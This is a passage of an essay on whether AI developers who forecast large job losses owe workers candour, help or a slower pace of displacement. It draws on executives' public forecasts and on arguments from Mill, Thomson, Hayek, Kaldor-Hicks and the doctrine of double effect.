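# Are AI developers who expect to displace workers responsible for how fast it happens?

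## What have AI developers predicted about jobs, and what responsibility is in question?

AI developers, the firms that build and sell AI models, have warned since 2025 that their products may put large numbers of people out of work. Displacement means losing a job, or much of its pay, because a machine or program now does the work. A firm that sells a product it expects to displace people may owe them something, such as a change slow enough that they can retrain, move or retire before their work disappears.

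The best-known warning came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20%. He added that AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest" about what was coming. Amodei had promoted Anthropic's newest models on stage the same day. He acknowledged the contradiction, but thought that hearing the warning would in itself leave workers "a little bit better off". He compared AI to a train that nobody can stop by stepping in front of it, but that people might steer ten degrees off its course.

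### How the forecasts changed

Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Amodei expected AI to match human abilities within two years. He limited his estimate to half of entry-level jobs because he expected such systems to take longer to spread through society. The forecast therefore depended on both how fast developers improved their models and how fast employers put them to use.

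Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, went further the next month. He said that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers, including lawyers and accountants, "within the next 12 to 18 months", or by August 2027 at the latest. By June he had softened this prediction. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that he said on a podcast that he expected AI to help such workers complete their tasks, not to replace their roles altogether. The two statements can both be true, because a job can outlast the automation of many of its tasks, but they are hard to reconcile if AI automates all of a lawyer's tasks and leaves few for it to help with.

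Amodei's tone also changed in the spring. On 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic event on financial services in New York, he invoked the Jevons paradox, William Stanley Jevons's nineteenth-century observation that total coal consumption rose once steam engines used coal more efficiently, because cheaper use stimulated demand. The same might happen with labour. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, clients buy more of them, and the demand for lawyers may even grow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that Amodei himself had raised a difficulty with this argument when he said that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies". Even this reassuring forecast depended on pace, because customers have to discover the cheaper service and employers have to expand before any new jobs appear.

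Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that "entire classes of jobs will go away", though he also expected entirely new classes of job to arrive. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns AI will wipe entire job categories*, in Tom's Guide, quotes both remarks, and Lichtenberg (2025) covered the conference in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*. That September, Altman said he was "confident" that many people who do customer support by phone or computer would lose their jobs, as Roche (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*.

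On 26 May 2026, at a Commonwealth Bank conference in Sydney, Altman said that AI would not bring a global "jobs apocalypse". Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) that he thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He did not think the technology itself had slowed down. According to the bank's own report of the interview, *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), he also said that AI is advancing faster than businesses and societies can absorb it, and that leaders should be open about their uncertainty.

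In the same week Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an AI ethics conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* treated the two appearances as a split between the companies. In June 2026 Amodei again took a view close to Olah's, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

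Anthropic's own economists have been more cautious. Peter McCrory, who leads them, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, a view that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, contrasted with Amodei's. In September the company published three scenarios for the economy in 2030, which Axios summarised in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026):

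- In the "modest" scenario AI does 4% of the economy's tasks, with little effect on jobs.
- In the "substantial" one it does 12% of tasks, unemployment rises to 4.6% and white-collar employment falls by about 4%.
- In the most extreme it does nearly a third of the economy's work, unemployment reaches nearly 12% and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%.

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's 10 to 20% range, and only the lower end of it. But the economists left out recessions and the chance that job losses reduce spending and cause more layoffs. They thought it could become clear in the next year or two which path the economy was on.

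The five-year warning was still in the news on 25 November 2026 (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*). US unemployment was 4.0% that month, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

It is hard to tell from these statements exactly what the developers expect. Amodei described what AI could do, Suleyman discussed tasks, and Altman's earlier warnings were mainly about particular occupations. Developers also have commercial reasons to predict either large or small job losses, because a forecast of mass automation advertises the product, while a milder one may calm regulators and the public. Kahn read the January essay as partly a marketing message, without doubting its sincerity, and Lichtenberg wondered whether political damage from the warnings had prompted the softer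 tone in May. The question of responsibility applies most strongly to Anthropic, whose leaders still regard very large displacement as possible. A developer that shares Altman's later view can deny that it foresees harm on that scale.

### Candour, help and pace

A developer that foresees job losses might owe people candour, help or a slower pace. A duty of candour would require it to tell the public and governments what losses it expects, and Amodei has said explicitly that developers have this duty.

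Help means anything that makes losing a job easier to bear, such as money, retraining or another job. In the 2025 interview, Amodei also suggested a "token tax", under which the government would collect perhaps 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn from the use of their models and redistribute it. In the January essay, he argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help society cope, including by helping people who lose their livelihoods to AI.

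A duty to pace is an obligation to slow or phase in a change so that the people it harms have time to adapt. Pace here means how fast displacement spreads through the workforce, regardless of the eventual total.

Suppose that AI will eventually take over the work of 100,000 insurance clerks. Employers might dismiss all of them within one year, or cut the same jobs over fifteen years, at about 6,700 a year. In both cases the developer publishes an accurate forecast beforehand, and every dismissed clerk receives the same retraining grant. The clerks would still care a great deal about the pace. Over fifteen years, many of them would retire or find other work before their jobs were cut, and young people would have time to choose another trade. If the cuts all came within one year, 100,000 people with similar skills would be looking for work at the same time. Customers, however, would benefit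 from faster cuts, because they would get a cheaper service sooner.

Anyone who thinks the developer is still responsible after it has told the truth and paid the grant believes in something like a duty to pace displacement. One objection is that a large enough grant would make up for any speed, so pace would matter only as a way to spend less on help. This objection is weaker when workers lose something that money does not easily replace, or when so many people need new jobs at once that retraining does not lead to work.

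Amodei has mostly looked to others to slow displacement. The 2025 Axios article included remedies distilled from conversations with Anthropic and others, one of which was to slow displacement by teaching workers how AI could help with their current tasks. In June 2026, Amodei wanted public policy to slow it through measures such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. He came closest to giving developers a role in the January essay, where he suggested that AI companies might steer business customers away from cutting costs and towards doing more with the same staff. He wrote that this "may buy us some time", but saw only "some room" for it because any competitive AI company would have to serve both kinds of customer.

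### Responsible in what sense, and compared with whom?

The word "responsible" has two senses in this debate, and a developer could be responsible in one sense but not the other. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, by blame or compensation, for harm already done, as a driver is after hitting a parked car. Forward-looking responsibility means having the task of preventing or reducing a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. For example, a lifeguard has the task of rescuing a swimmer who ignored the warning flags, even though the lifeguard didn't cause the danger.

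To hold a developer responsible in the backward-looking sense, a critic has to identify people who lost work, trace the loss to the developer's models, and show that selling those models was wrong or at least calls for compensation. Most of the displacement that Amodei predicted has not happened, so for now this charge is largely hypothetical. A forward-looking claim does not require fault. It may rest on the fact that a developer sees new capabilities before its customers do and decides when to release them and at what price. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals published alongside Amodei's essay of the same name, uses the word in this sense when it says of displacement that "our responsibility is to prepare for it and respond to it". A firm could prepare and respond while still releasing new models as fast as it could.

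The question about pace is mainly forward-looking, because displacement can be slowed only before it happens. A backward-looking question could arise later if a developer could have slowed the change, had a duty to do so, and did not.

Outside the developer's own staff, the decision to dismiss workers belongs to the adopter, the employer that uses AI in its own operations. A bank that buys access to Claude can close a department, leave vacancies unfilled, or keep everybody and take on more business. Amodei made the same point in New York in May, saying that companies can do the same thing with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have, which "requires creativity". The developer acts earlier, by choosing what to build, when to sell it, what to charge and which uses to promote.

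Some firms both develop AI and adopt it. Meta, which builds its own models, had laid off nearly 8,000 employees by late May 2026, after projecting at least $125 billion in capital spending on AI for the year. Other employers, including Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify, had linked staff restructurings to what AI can do. Such statements do not establish that AI caused the cuts. Sophia Velastegui, formerly chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff, and that layoffs can offset what companies spend on AI.

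### The main answers

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what a developer ought to do. The main positions are:

- No duty beyond the law: a developer that competes lawfully wrongs nobody by selling a better tool, and adjusting to it is a matter for workers, employers and governments.
- Candour and preparation only: a developer must say what job losses it expects and help society get ready for them, but it may release its products as quickly as it likes.
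- A duty to pace: a developer should itself slow or stage the change, for instance through the timing, price or marketing of its products, so that workers have time to adapt.
- A duty to press for common rules: a developer that slowed down alone would mostly lose business to its rivals, so it should campaign for rules that bind all of them.
- A duty to go faster: delay keeps cheaper services, medical advances and economic growth from people who would benefit, so a developer should hurry, and society should compensate the losers out of the gains.

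Several of these responsibilities are compatible. A developer can be candid, ask for common rules and keep selling its newest models in the meantime, which is roughly Anthropic's position, judging by its public statements. But a duty to pace and a duty to go faster cannot both apply to the same product at the same time. People who disagree about which of the two applies may agree on every forecast and differ only on how to weigh a clerk's lost wages against a patient's wait for a new drug.

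## Is it wrong to cost people their jobs by selling something better?

A firm that wins customers by selling something better usually owes its rivals nothing, and the simplest defence of AI developers is that they are doing the same. A competitive harm is a loss someone suffers because customers or employers freely choose a better or cheaper alternative. When an insurer replaces its clerks with software that handles claims for less, the clerks suffer a competitive harm, even if nobody lied to them, threatened them or broke a contract.

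The best-known version of this defence comes from chapter 5 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that society may interfere with people's conduct only to prevent harm to others, but that not every harm justifies interference. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort, but Mill thought everyone is better off if people pursue their aims without worrying about such losses. He concluded that the losers have no right, legal or moral, "to immunity from this kind of suffering", and have a complaint only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

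Mill's argument covers a displaced clerk if we see the clerk as selling clerical work to an insurer, which then finds a cheaper seller. A developer would fall under Mill's exceptions if it lied about what its product could do, but not if it sold the product honestly.

Mill called trade "a social act" that society has the authority to regulate, and he did not think sellers have a basic right to sell whatever they like. He accepted that governments may protect workers in dangerous occupations, but he opposed most restrictions on trade because he thought free competition gave people cheaper and better goods. If competition stopped serving the general interest, his reason for leaving it alone would weaken.

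The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended competition by appealing to rights instead. *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?* (Endörfer 2021) quotes her example, in which you have a cupboard full of handmade lace to sell tomorrow. This afternoon I invent a machine that cheaply makes lace only an expert can tell from yours. I have harmed you, but I have not touched your lace, and Thomson thought it clear that I have infringed none of your rights. It is also hard to see what the right would be, since if lacemakers had a right not to face competition, everybody else would have it too, including the older lacemakers whose customers you took when you started.

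### Why economists treat price effects differently from pollution

Economists call a side effect on somebody else's welfare an externality. When the effect reaches people through prices, they call it a pecuniary externality.

Endörfer compares two cases. In the first, a drug company saves money by dumping toxic waste in a river, and villagers downstream suffer liver damage. In the second, Ann's only income comes from selling apples at a weekly market, until a company called CheapPears starts selling good, cheap pears next to her. Her customers switch, and she has to close her stall. Ann may end up as badly off as the villagers, but most economists would want the state to act only against the polluter.

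Their reason is efficiency. The polluter uses the river without paying for the damage, so its drugs are too cheap and it makes too many of them. A tax can correct this. CheapPears pays its own costs, and its customers gain from what Ann loses. Suppose stallholders sell 1,000 apples at $2 each, and competition pushes the price down to $1.50. The stallholders lose $500 on those apples, and the buyers save $500. In a perfectly competitive market, the buyers always gain at least as much as the sellers lose.

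An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Such a change is possible where there is pollution, but a fall in the price of apples only moves money from sellers to buyers. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a column on Libertarianism.org, treats price effects like this as a sign that the market is working.

This reasoning depends on demanding conditions, including that people can insure themselves against risks. Young clerks can't buy insurance against the end of clerical work, and economists including Joseph Stiglitz have shown since the 1980s that price effects can make an economy less efficient when such insurance is missing.

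In *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* (1992), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman questioned how much the difference between price effects and pollution matters morally. He argued that side effects are the rule in human dealings, and that both natural-rights theories and welfare economics go badly wrong by treating them as exceptions. In a passage that Endörfer quotes, he wrote that price effects can drive people from their homes, jobs, families and countries "on pain of starvation". He doubted that anyone could plausibly deny that actions with such effects raise questions of justice. When a critic asked for an argument and not just an appeal to intuition, Hausman replied that he was already very close to the foundations of morality and doubted that he could find a more secure premise.

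He also cited two economists, Tibor Scitovsky and Martin Shubik, on why their profession pays so little attention to price effects. The effects disappear in the standard model, which describes an economy after all prices have settled. The model leaves out the period when displaced workers lose most, while they are looking for work or retraining.

This shows that a change can be efficient and still unjust, not that CheapPears wronged Ann. Endörfer makes the same point with a deliberately crude example. Alice would enjoy breaking Bob's legs and values doing so at $50. Bob values keeping them intact at $60, so he pays her $51 to leave him alone. The deal leaves Alice $1 better off and Bob $9 better off than if she had broken his legs, but the state should obviously protect Bob anyway. Mill could easily explain why, since Alice is threatening force, but that explanation doesn't rest on efficiency.

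### What Mill wrote about machinery

Eleven years earlier, in Book I, chapter 6 of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill had written about workers who lose their jobs to machines. He was much more worried about them than the passage in *On Liberty* might suggest.

He imagined a landowner who pays labourers 2,000 quarters of corn a year (a quarter is an old measure of grain) and harvests 2,400, for a profit of 400. One year, half the labourers permanently improve the land, and from then on the farm needs only half as many people. Suppose the harvest drops to 1,500 quarters, but the owner now pays only 1,000 for labour and keeps 500. The owner is richer, although the farm produces less food and half the labourers have lost their jobs.

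Mill thought workers as a whole rarely suffered in this way, even temporarily, because employers introduced improvements "very gradually" and paid for them out of new savings. He wrote that workers as a whole would suffer if large improvements came suddenly. He thought this would probably have happened in the railway boom of the 1840s if companies had built on schedule every line Parliament approved in 1845, but they could not raise the capital fast enough.

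This argument assumes a limited fund for wages, an idea that economists no longer accept and that Mill himself backed away from in 1869. His reassurance also depended on new machinery spreading slowly. AI might spread faster than railways did, because a developer can sell a finished model to thousands of employers at once, although running the model still requires data centres.

Mill thought that if investment in machinery ever moved fast enough to cut seriously into the money for wages, legislators would have to take measures for "moderating its rapidity". He also thought that improvements would almost always put some group of people out of work, even if total employment held up, and that legislators could have no more legitimate concern than the interests of the people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

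Mill accepted something like a duty to control the pace of change, but he gave it to legislators, and only for changes fast enough to hurt workers in general. When a machine threatened a single trade, he wanted the government to relieve the harm and prevent it if possible, but he didn't say it had to slow the machine's adoption.

### Is the claim on the inventor or on the state?

Mill's two passages are consistent. He holds that people who lose to fair competition have no claim on the winner, but that the state should look after them. He does not give workers a claim on the inventor in either passage.

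There are good practical reasons to leave helping displaced workers to the state. An inventor often collects only a small part of the gains, while customers and employers get the rest. The inventor also may not know who lost work because of the product. A government can treat all displaced workers alike, whether they lost their jobs to a machine, to imports or to a change in fashion.

Endörfer thinks this arrangement is too lenient on the people who caused the loss. If the state supports Ann out of general taxation, taxpayers who never bought a pear pay as much as CheapPears and its customers. He argues that the seller and its customers should pay more than people who had nothing to do with her loss, just as Alice should bear more of the burden than other taxpayers if she breaks Bob's legs. The state might set taxes according to how involved people are in causing severe losses, or limit sales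 with quotas. A quota on AI services would be one way to slow displacement.

The comparison with Alice is weak, because Bob has a right to his legs but Ann has no right to her customers. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote the most detailed modern account of Mill's principle, counted a loss as a harm in the relevant sense only if it also wronged the victim. If Feinberg was right, Endörfer still has to show that CheapPears wronged Ann. Endörfer's better argument is that we should not assume property rules are just when they allow people to end up destitute. But that is an objection to the rules, which governments make. The principle also concerns when the state may interfere, so it doesn't follow that CheapPears must hold back when the law allows it to sell.

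I would therefore give the state the main duty to help displaced workers. But governments sometimes do nothing, and a developer cannot comfortably tell these workers to ask the government for help while it lobbies against the taxes that would pay for it. Amodei's proposal for a token tax fits well with giving the state this duty, as long as Anthropic supports such a tax when a legislature considers one.

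### Did workers have a right to expect that their work would last?

A paralegal might borrow $40,000 for a training course and buy a house near the city's law firms because she reasonably believes that firms will need paralegals for decades. According to the legitimate-expectations argument, people who plan their lives around such a belief have a claim when somebody upsets it, even if nobody breaks a contract.

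The University of East Anglia's *Should governmental administrative agencies be forced by the courts* summarises the political theorist Alexander Brown's account of legitimate expectations. On this account, an expectation is legitimate because a government agency was responsible for creating it, whether or not the expectation was just. Brown would still let agencies frustrate legitimate expectations for the public good, so long as they pay adequate compensation. Suppose a tax agency tells its staff that an office will stay open for ten years, and fifty of them move house to work there. If the agency closes the office after two years, it may be acting properly, but it owes those fifty people compensation.

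This account gives the paralegal little basis for a complaint against a developer. Her college, her employer or a government careers service may have encouraged her to expect a long career, but the developer probably did not. Brown was also writing about public bodies, which have duties to citizens that private firms lack. His reasoning could extend to a developer that assured workers its product would only assist them and then sold it to their employers as a replacement.

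Defenders of free markets reply that nobody promised the paralegal a market for her work. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that markets coordinate people's plans "only at the price of a constant disappointment of some expectations" (quoted in DBx 2019, *Bonus Quotation of the Day*). *Should Trade's 'Losers' Be Compensated?* (Boudreaux 2022) opens with Hayek's similar remark that the law can protect some expectations but never all. Econlib's *Do Externalities Matter for Economic Analysis* reports the related view that owners in a market economy should expect that other people may reduce the exchange value of their property but may not physically damage it. Applied to a paralegal, this view would allow a competitor to make her skills worth less but not to injure her.

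This is a good reply to anyone who claims a right to keep a particular job, but it is less convincing against people who claim only a right to some time to adjust. The paralegal knew that trades decline, and she may have expected hers to shrink over a working life, as many have. She could accept that risk without expecting the whole occupation to vanish in eighteen months. Even if her expectation about speed was reasonable, that doesn't establish who has to protect it.

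Hayek also argued that people who agreed to play the market game and profited from it are morally obliged to accept the results when they lose. Endörfer answers that staying in a trade is poor evidence of consent. Ann could switch from apples to lemons at some cost, but the villagers could also pay to move away from the polluted river, and nobody thinks they consent to the pollution by staying. He adds that people can rationally accept the market's risks only if they expect to gain overall, which is harder to expect without savings to get through a bad outcome. Unemployment benefits and other protection would therefore strengthen Hayek's argument.

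### A service that gains more than it costs

Suppose a new AI service saves customers $100 million a year, after they pay for it, and costs 1,000 workers $60 million a year in lost pay, or $60,000 each. The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, counts a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The test doesn't require the winners to actually pay, so the service passes even if the workers receive nothing.

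| | No compensation | Customers pay workers $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $100 million gain | $40 million gain |
| Workers | $60 million loss | No loss |
| Total | $40 million gain | $40 million gain |

The service passes the test because customers could cover the workers' $60 million loss and still keep $40 million. It also passes if the workers get nothing, since the total is the same in both columns.

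So passing the test cannot settle what anyone owes the workers. A thief who stole $60 and turned it into $100 would pass it too. The test also counts every dollar equally. If the service has a million customers, each saves $100 a year, while each worker may lose a whole year's pay. Endörfer sets the test aside because it does not fit easily with a principle against harming others.

Hicks had a better defence of the test than simply that total gains exceed total losses. He thought that if a society kept making changes that passed the test, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run, because the people who lost from one change would gain from many others. This may be true of a 25-year-old who loses one job and then enjoys forty years of cheaper services, but it is much less comforting to a 58-year-old who never finds comparable work again.

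Even if the workers are entitled to compensation, the test gives no way to decide who should pay it. Customers gain the most as a group, but each gets only a small share of that gain. If the developer makes $20 million in profit on the service, it cannot pay $60 million from that profit, so it would have to pass most of the bill to customers by raising its price. Taxpayers could also pay, which would spread the cost to people who never used the service.

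The example also gives a reason not to slow down. If the developer held the service back for a year, the workers would keep their $60 million, but customers would lose $100 million. Paying the workers $60 million would protect their incomes just as well for $40 million less. On these figures, delay makes sense only if nobody will pay the compensation, or if the workers would lose something that money cannot replace.

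### Does scale change the case?

The usual defence of competition depends on the losers finding other work. A pear seller who loses her customers to a cheaper rival might sell lemons instead, or work for the rival. A thousand clerks in a large city might find other office jobs within a few months. But if AI displaced clerks, translators, paralegals and customer-service staff at the same time, they would all apply for the same openings, and fewer employers would want the skills they share.

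A hundred services like the one above would save customers $10 billion a year and displace 100,000 workers. If each worker still lost $60,000, the total loss would be $6 billion, and the services together would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test as easily as one did. But with more people looking for work at once, each might be unemployed for longer or have to accept lower pay. If the loss per worker rose to $110,000 over the same period, the total would be $11 billion and the services would fail. A group of services could therefore do more harm than good even if each one passed the test when considered alone.

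Large-scale job loss also weakens the argument that, over a lifetime, everyone gains from open competition. People can accept a rule under which they occasionally lose a job if they usually find another and enjoy cheaper goods in the meantime. If unemployment rose to the 10 to 20% that Amodei has warned of, and stayed there, many people would lose their main source of income, perhaps permanently, and cheaper legal advice would not make up for that.

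An economy in which machines do much more of the work could be much richer. A government could then afford generous support for the people who lost out, and rapid change would have helped pay for it. This is a reason to pay them more rather than slow the change, unless the money would arrive too late to help them.

Large-scale displacement would probably come from many developers and thousands of employers, each making sales and staffing decisions that would do little harm alone. That fits Mill's view that legislators should be the ones to moderate the pace, since they can act on the combined effect. A small developer can reasonably say that its sales make little difference, but a developer with a large share of the market has less of an excuse, because its sales alone might displace more people than the labour market could absorb.

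## Does predicting job losses make a developer more responsible for them?

People usually blame somebody less for a harm that they could not have foreseen. Suppose a chemist sells a new hair dye that later turns out to cause a rare allergy, which no test could have detected when the dye went on sale. The customers may deserve compensation, but few people would say the chemist acted badly. Philosophers call this the knowledge condition on responsibility: somebody is to blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that their action might cause it. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought ignorance could excuse people unless drink or carelessness had caused it.

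A developer that has publicly predicted mass job losses cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee them. But it needs an excuse only if it has done something wrong, and foresight alone doesn't make a permissible action wrong. A grocer who opens a shop across the road from another grocer expects to take some of her customers, but on Mill's account of competition, he wrongs her no more than if he had never noticed her shop. Foresight matters more when the expected loss is so large that a decent person would take it into account, or when the person who foresees it could easily reduce it.

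### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to say when people may knowingly cause harm. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that somebody who kills an attacker may intend only to save their own life, but acts wrongly if they use more force than they need. Modern versions generally allow an action with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

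- The action is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. This is the proportionality requirement.

The standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One attacks an arms factory, knowing the explosion will kill some people who live nearby. The other bombs houses to terrify the population into surrender. The doctrine may permit attacking the factory, but it forbids bombing the houses, even if both attacks kill the same number of people.

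Some philosophers reject the distinction between intending a consequence and foreseeing it. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that for moral purposes we should count people as intending every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. On this view, a developer that expects to displace workers counts as intending to displace them. That seems too strong, since a dentist who expects a filling to hurt does not intend the pain and would use a painless method if one existed.

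The political theorist Michael Walzer accepted the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), but thought it excused soldiers too easily. He argued that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must also try to reduce them, even if that means accepting some extra risk. By analogy, a developer that regrets displacing workers would have to spend money or give up sales to reduce the displacement. It is unclear how much it would have to give up, because killing civilians is far worse than displacing workers.

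### Three firms that sell the same software

Suppose three firms sell insurers the same software for handling claims, and each firm's sales will put 10,000 clerks out of work. CutStaff advertises its software as a way to close the claims department. FairWarning says publicly that its software will probably cost many clerks their jobs, and that it regrets this. TightLip's managers have an internal forecast as grim as FairWarning's, but they never mention it.

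CutStaff is the closest of the three to Mechanize, a startup that openly aims to automate all work and argues for doing so quickly. CutStaff needs insurers to stop paying clerks, but that doesn't mean it intends to harm the clerks, because it would make just as much money if every clerk found a better job the next morning.

This defence is too easy, because the pilot who bombs houses could also say that he only needs the residents to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some effects are so close to what a person intends that it makes little sense to call them side effects. Losing a salary is very close to hardship for a clerk with rent to pay and no savings.

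Whether FairWarning intends displacement depends on why insurers buy its software. Suppose an insurer spends $6 million a year on 100 clerks, and FairWarning charges $2 million a year for software that can do all their work. If the insurer dismisses the clerks, it saves $4 million a year. If it keeps them, it needs enough new business to cover the extra $2 million. If most customers buy the software to cut staff, FairWarning depends on job losses as much as CutStaff does. If most buy it to expand, displacement is a side effect. FairWarning's sales records would therefore be better evidence of its intentions than its expressions of regret.

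All three firms fare the same under the proportionality requirement, because their products have the same benefits and harms. Meeting the requirement also depends on whether they could get the same benefits with less harm. If a firm could sell to insurers in stages, lose little by doing so and give thousands of clerks time to find other work, selling to all the insurers at once is hard to justify.

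TightLip knows as much as FairWarning and causes the same losses, so saying nothing does not reduce its responsibility. If developers have a duty of candour, TightLip has also breached it by withholding a forecast the clerks could have used to plan.

Suppose instead that TightLip's managers never made a forecast and had no idea what would happen to the clerks. They would still be at fault, like a driver who never checks the brakes, because any competent firm selling software to do a clerk's whole job would ask what happens to the clerk. Public warnings also make ignorance harder to excuse. After Amodei's interview in May 2025, no large developer could plausibly claim that it had never thought of the possibility of job losses.

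What a firm should do before jobs are lost depends mainly on what it ought to foresee. If it depended on what the firm actually believed, a firm with a pessimistic chief executive would owe workers more than a firm with an optimistic one, even if they sold identical products. Actual beliefs matter more when we judge the firm afterwards, because we usually judge people who knowingly cause harm more harshly than people who are careless. A public forecast is evidence of what the firm believed, but it adds little responsibility unless the firm also promises to do something.

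Forecasts can also be wrong. In May 2026 Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, according to Axios. If the job losses never come, nobody can hold OpenAI responsible for them in the backward-looking sense. We could still criticise a firm that expected serious harm and took no precautions, as we criticise a drunk driver who happens to get home safely.

### Is a warning an admission?

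Some critics think a developer that believes its own warnings should stop. In *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, a post in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero (2025) answered Amodei with "Then stop." Amodei had spoken of a duty to be honest. Romero replied that it is little comfort to be told that someone is going to kill you, and that the producers of a technology have a duty to avoid the damage they expect or at least compensate for it.

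The comparison with killing assumes that displacing workers violates their rights, which Mill and Thomson denied. But Romero is right that being honest about a harm doesn't settle what else a developer owes. A landlord who tells the tenants that the stairs are rotten still has to mend them. Romero also accepts compensation as an alternative to prevention, so by his standard a developer could carry on if somebody compensated the workers. Amodei's proposed token tax would provide some of that compensation, but only if a legislature passed it.

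Other critics suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising. Days after a major update to Claude, CNN (2025) described Amodei's forecast as "just outrageous enough to draw attention" to Anthropic's work. It also mocked the idea that the forecast made him "one of the good ones". Dunham (2026) reports in *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning* that some observers had started to call such warnings "doom trolling" by June 2026.

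A commercial motive is a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Anthropic has also published research that found little effect on unemployment, which is hard to explain if the company only wants to advertise how many people its product can replace. But this research is weak evidence of sincerity, because the findings might also reassure regulators.

Deep Ganguli, who leads the Anthropic team that studies Claude's effects on work, has noticed the tension. He said that "we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths" and that he thinks about it all the time. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, credits the remark to a TIME investigation, probably "The War for AI", a cover story about Anthropic. Booth describes reporting that story with his colleague Billy Perrigo in *Behind my first TIME cover*. Alongside the remark, Hvylya reports that annual revenue from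 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had passed $2.5 billion.

The best defence of Anthropic's position is that a warning gives other people time to prepare. Ravin Jesuthasan, a consultant at Mercer who helps employers redesign work, told Dunham that he took the developers' warnings "as an indication of what was possible", though not inevitable. He advises employers to plan for a range of scenarios and to work out which tasks within each job AI will affect. A government could also use a warning to expand unemployment insurance before more workers need it.

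A warning helps more when it is specific. Since 1988, US law has required most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. Workers who get this notice learn that their own jobs will end, and roughly when. A student deciding whether to train as a paralegal can do much less with Amodei's forecast, which covers every kind of entry-level office work over a period of up to five years. If the forecast is wrong, she may give up a good career because of it. A developer that relies on this defence should therefore say which tasks it expects its models to take over, when, how confident it is, and what evidence would change its forecast.

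### The incentive to stay silent

If forecasting job losses gave a firm extra duties, firms would learn not to make forecasts. Suppose FairWarning's prediction obliges it to spend $20 million helping clerks, while TightLip owes nothing because it kept quiet. FairWarning's managers will probably say less next time. They might also stop paying for the research, so that nobody could later find an awkward forecast in their files.

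*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a feature about Anthropic's societal impacts team, reports that Ganguli wants to find "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have incentives not to publicise. It adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's other big competitors have no direct equivalent of the team. If critics punish Anthropic for what the team publishes and ignore companies that don't do such research, those competitors will have even less reason to set up a similar team.

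Basing duties on what a competent developer ought to foresee would help, because TightLip would owe the clerks as much as FairWarning and could not save money by staying silent. Governments could also require all large developers to report the job losses they expect and how customers use their models, so that honest firms would not be at a disadvantage.

If a shop mends a broken step after a customer trips on it, American courts generally do not let the customer use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, partly because the rule's drafters did not want to discourage repairs. A legislature could protect honest forecasts in the same way, by stopping claimants from using them to prove fault. It would have to let claimants prove fault with other evidence, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by publishing forecasts of job losses without changing what it does.

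### What has happened to employment so far

Developers' duties also depend on how likely the forecasts are to come true. Three groups of researchers have tracked AI's effect on American jobs in different ways. Each had to decide which jobs are "exposed" to AI, meaning roughly that AI can do or speed up many of their tasks.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

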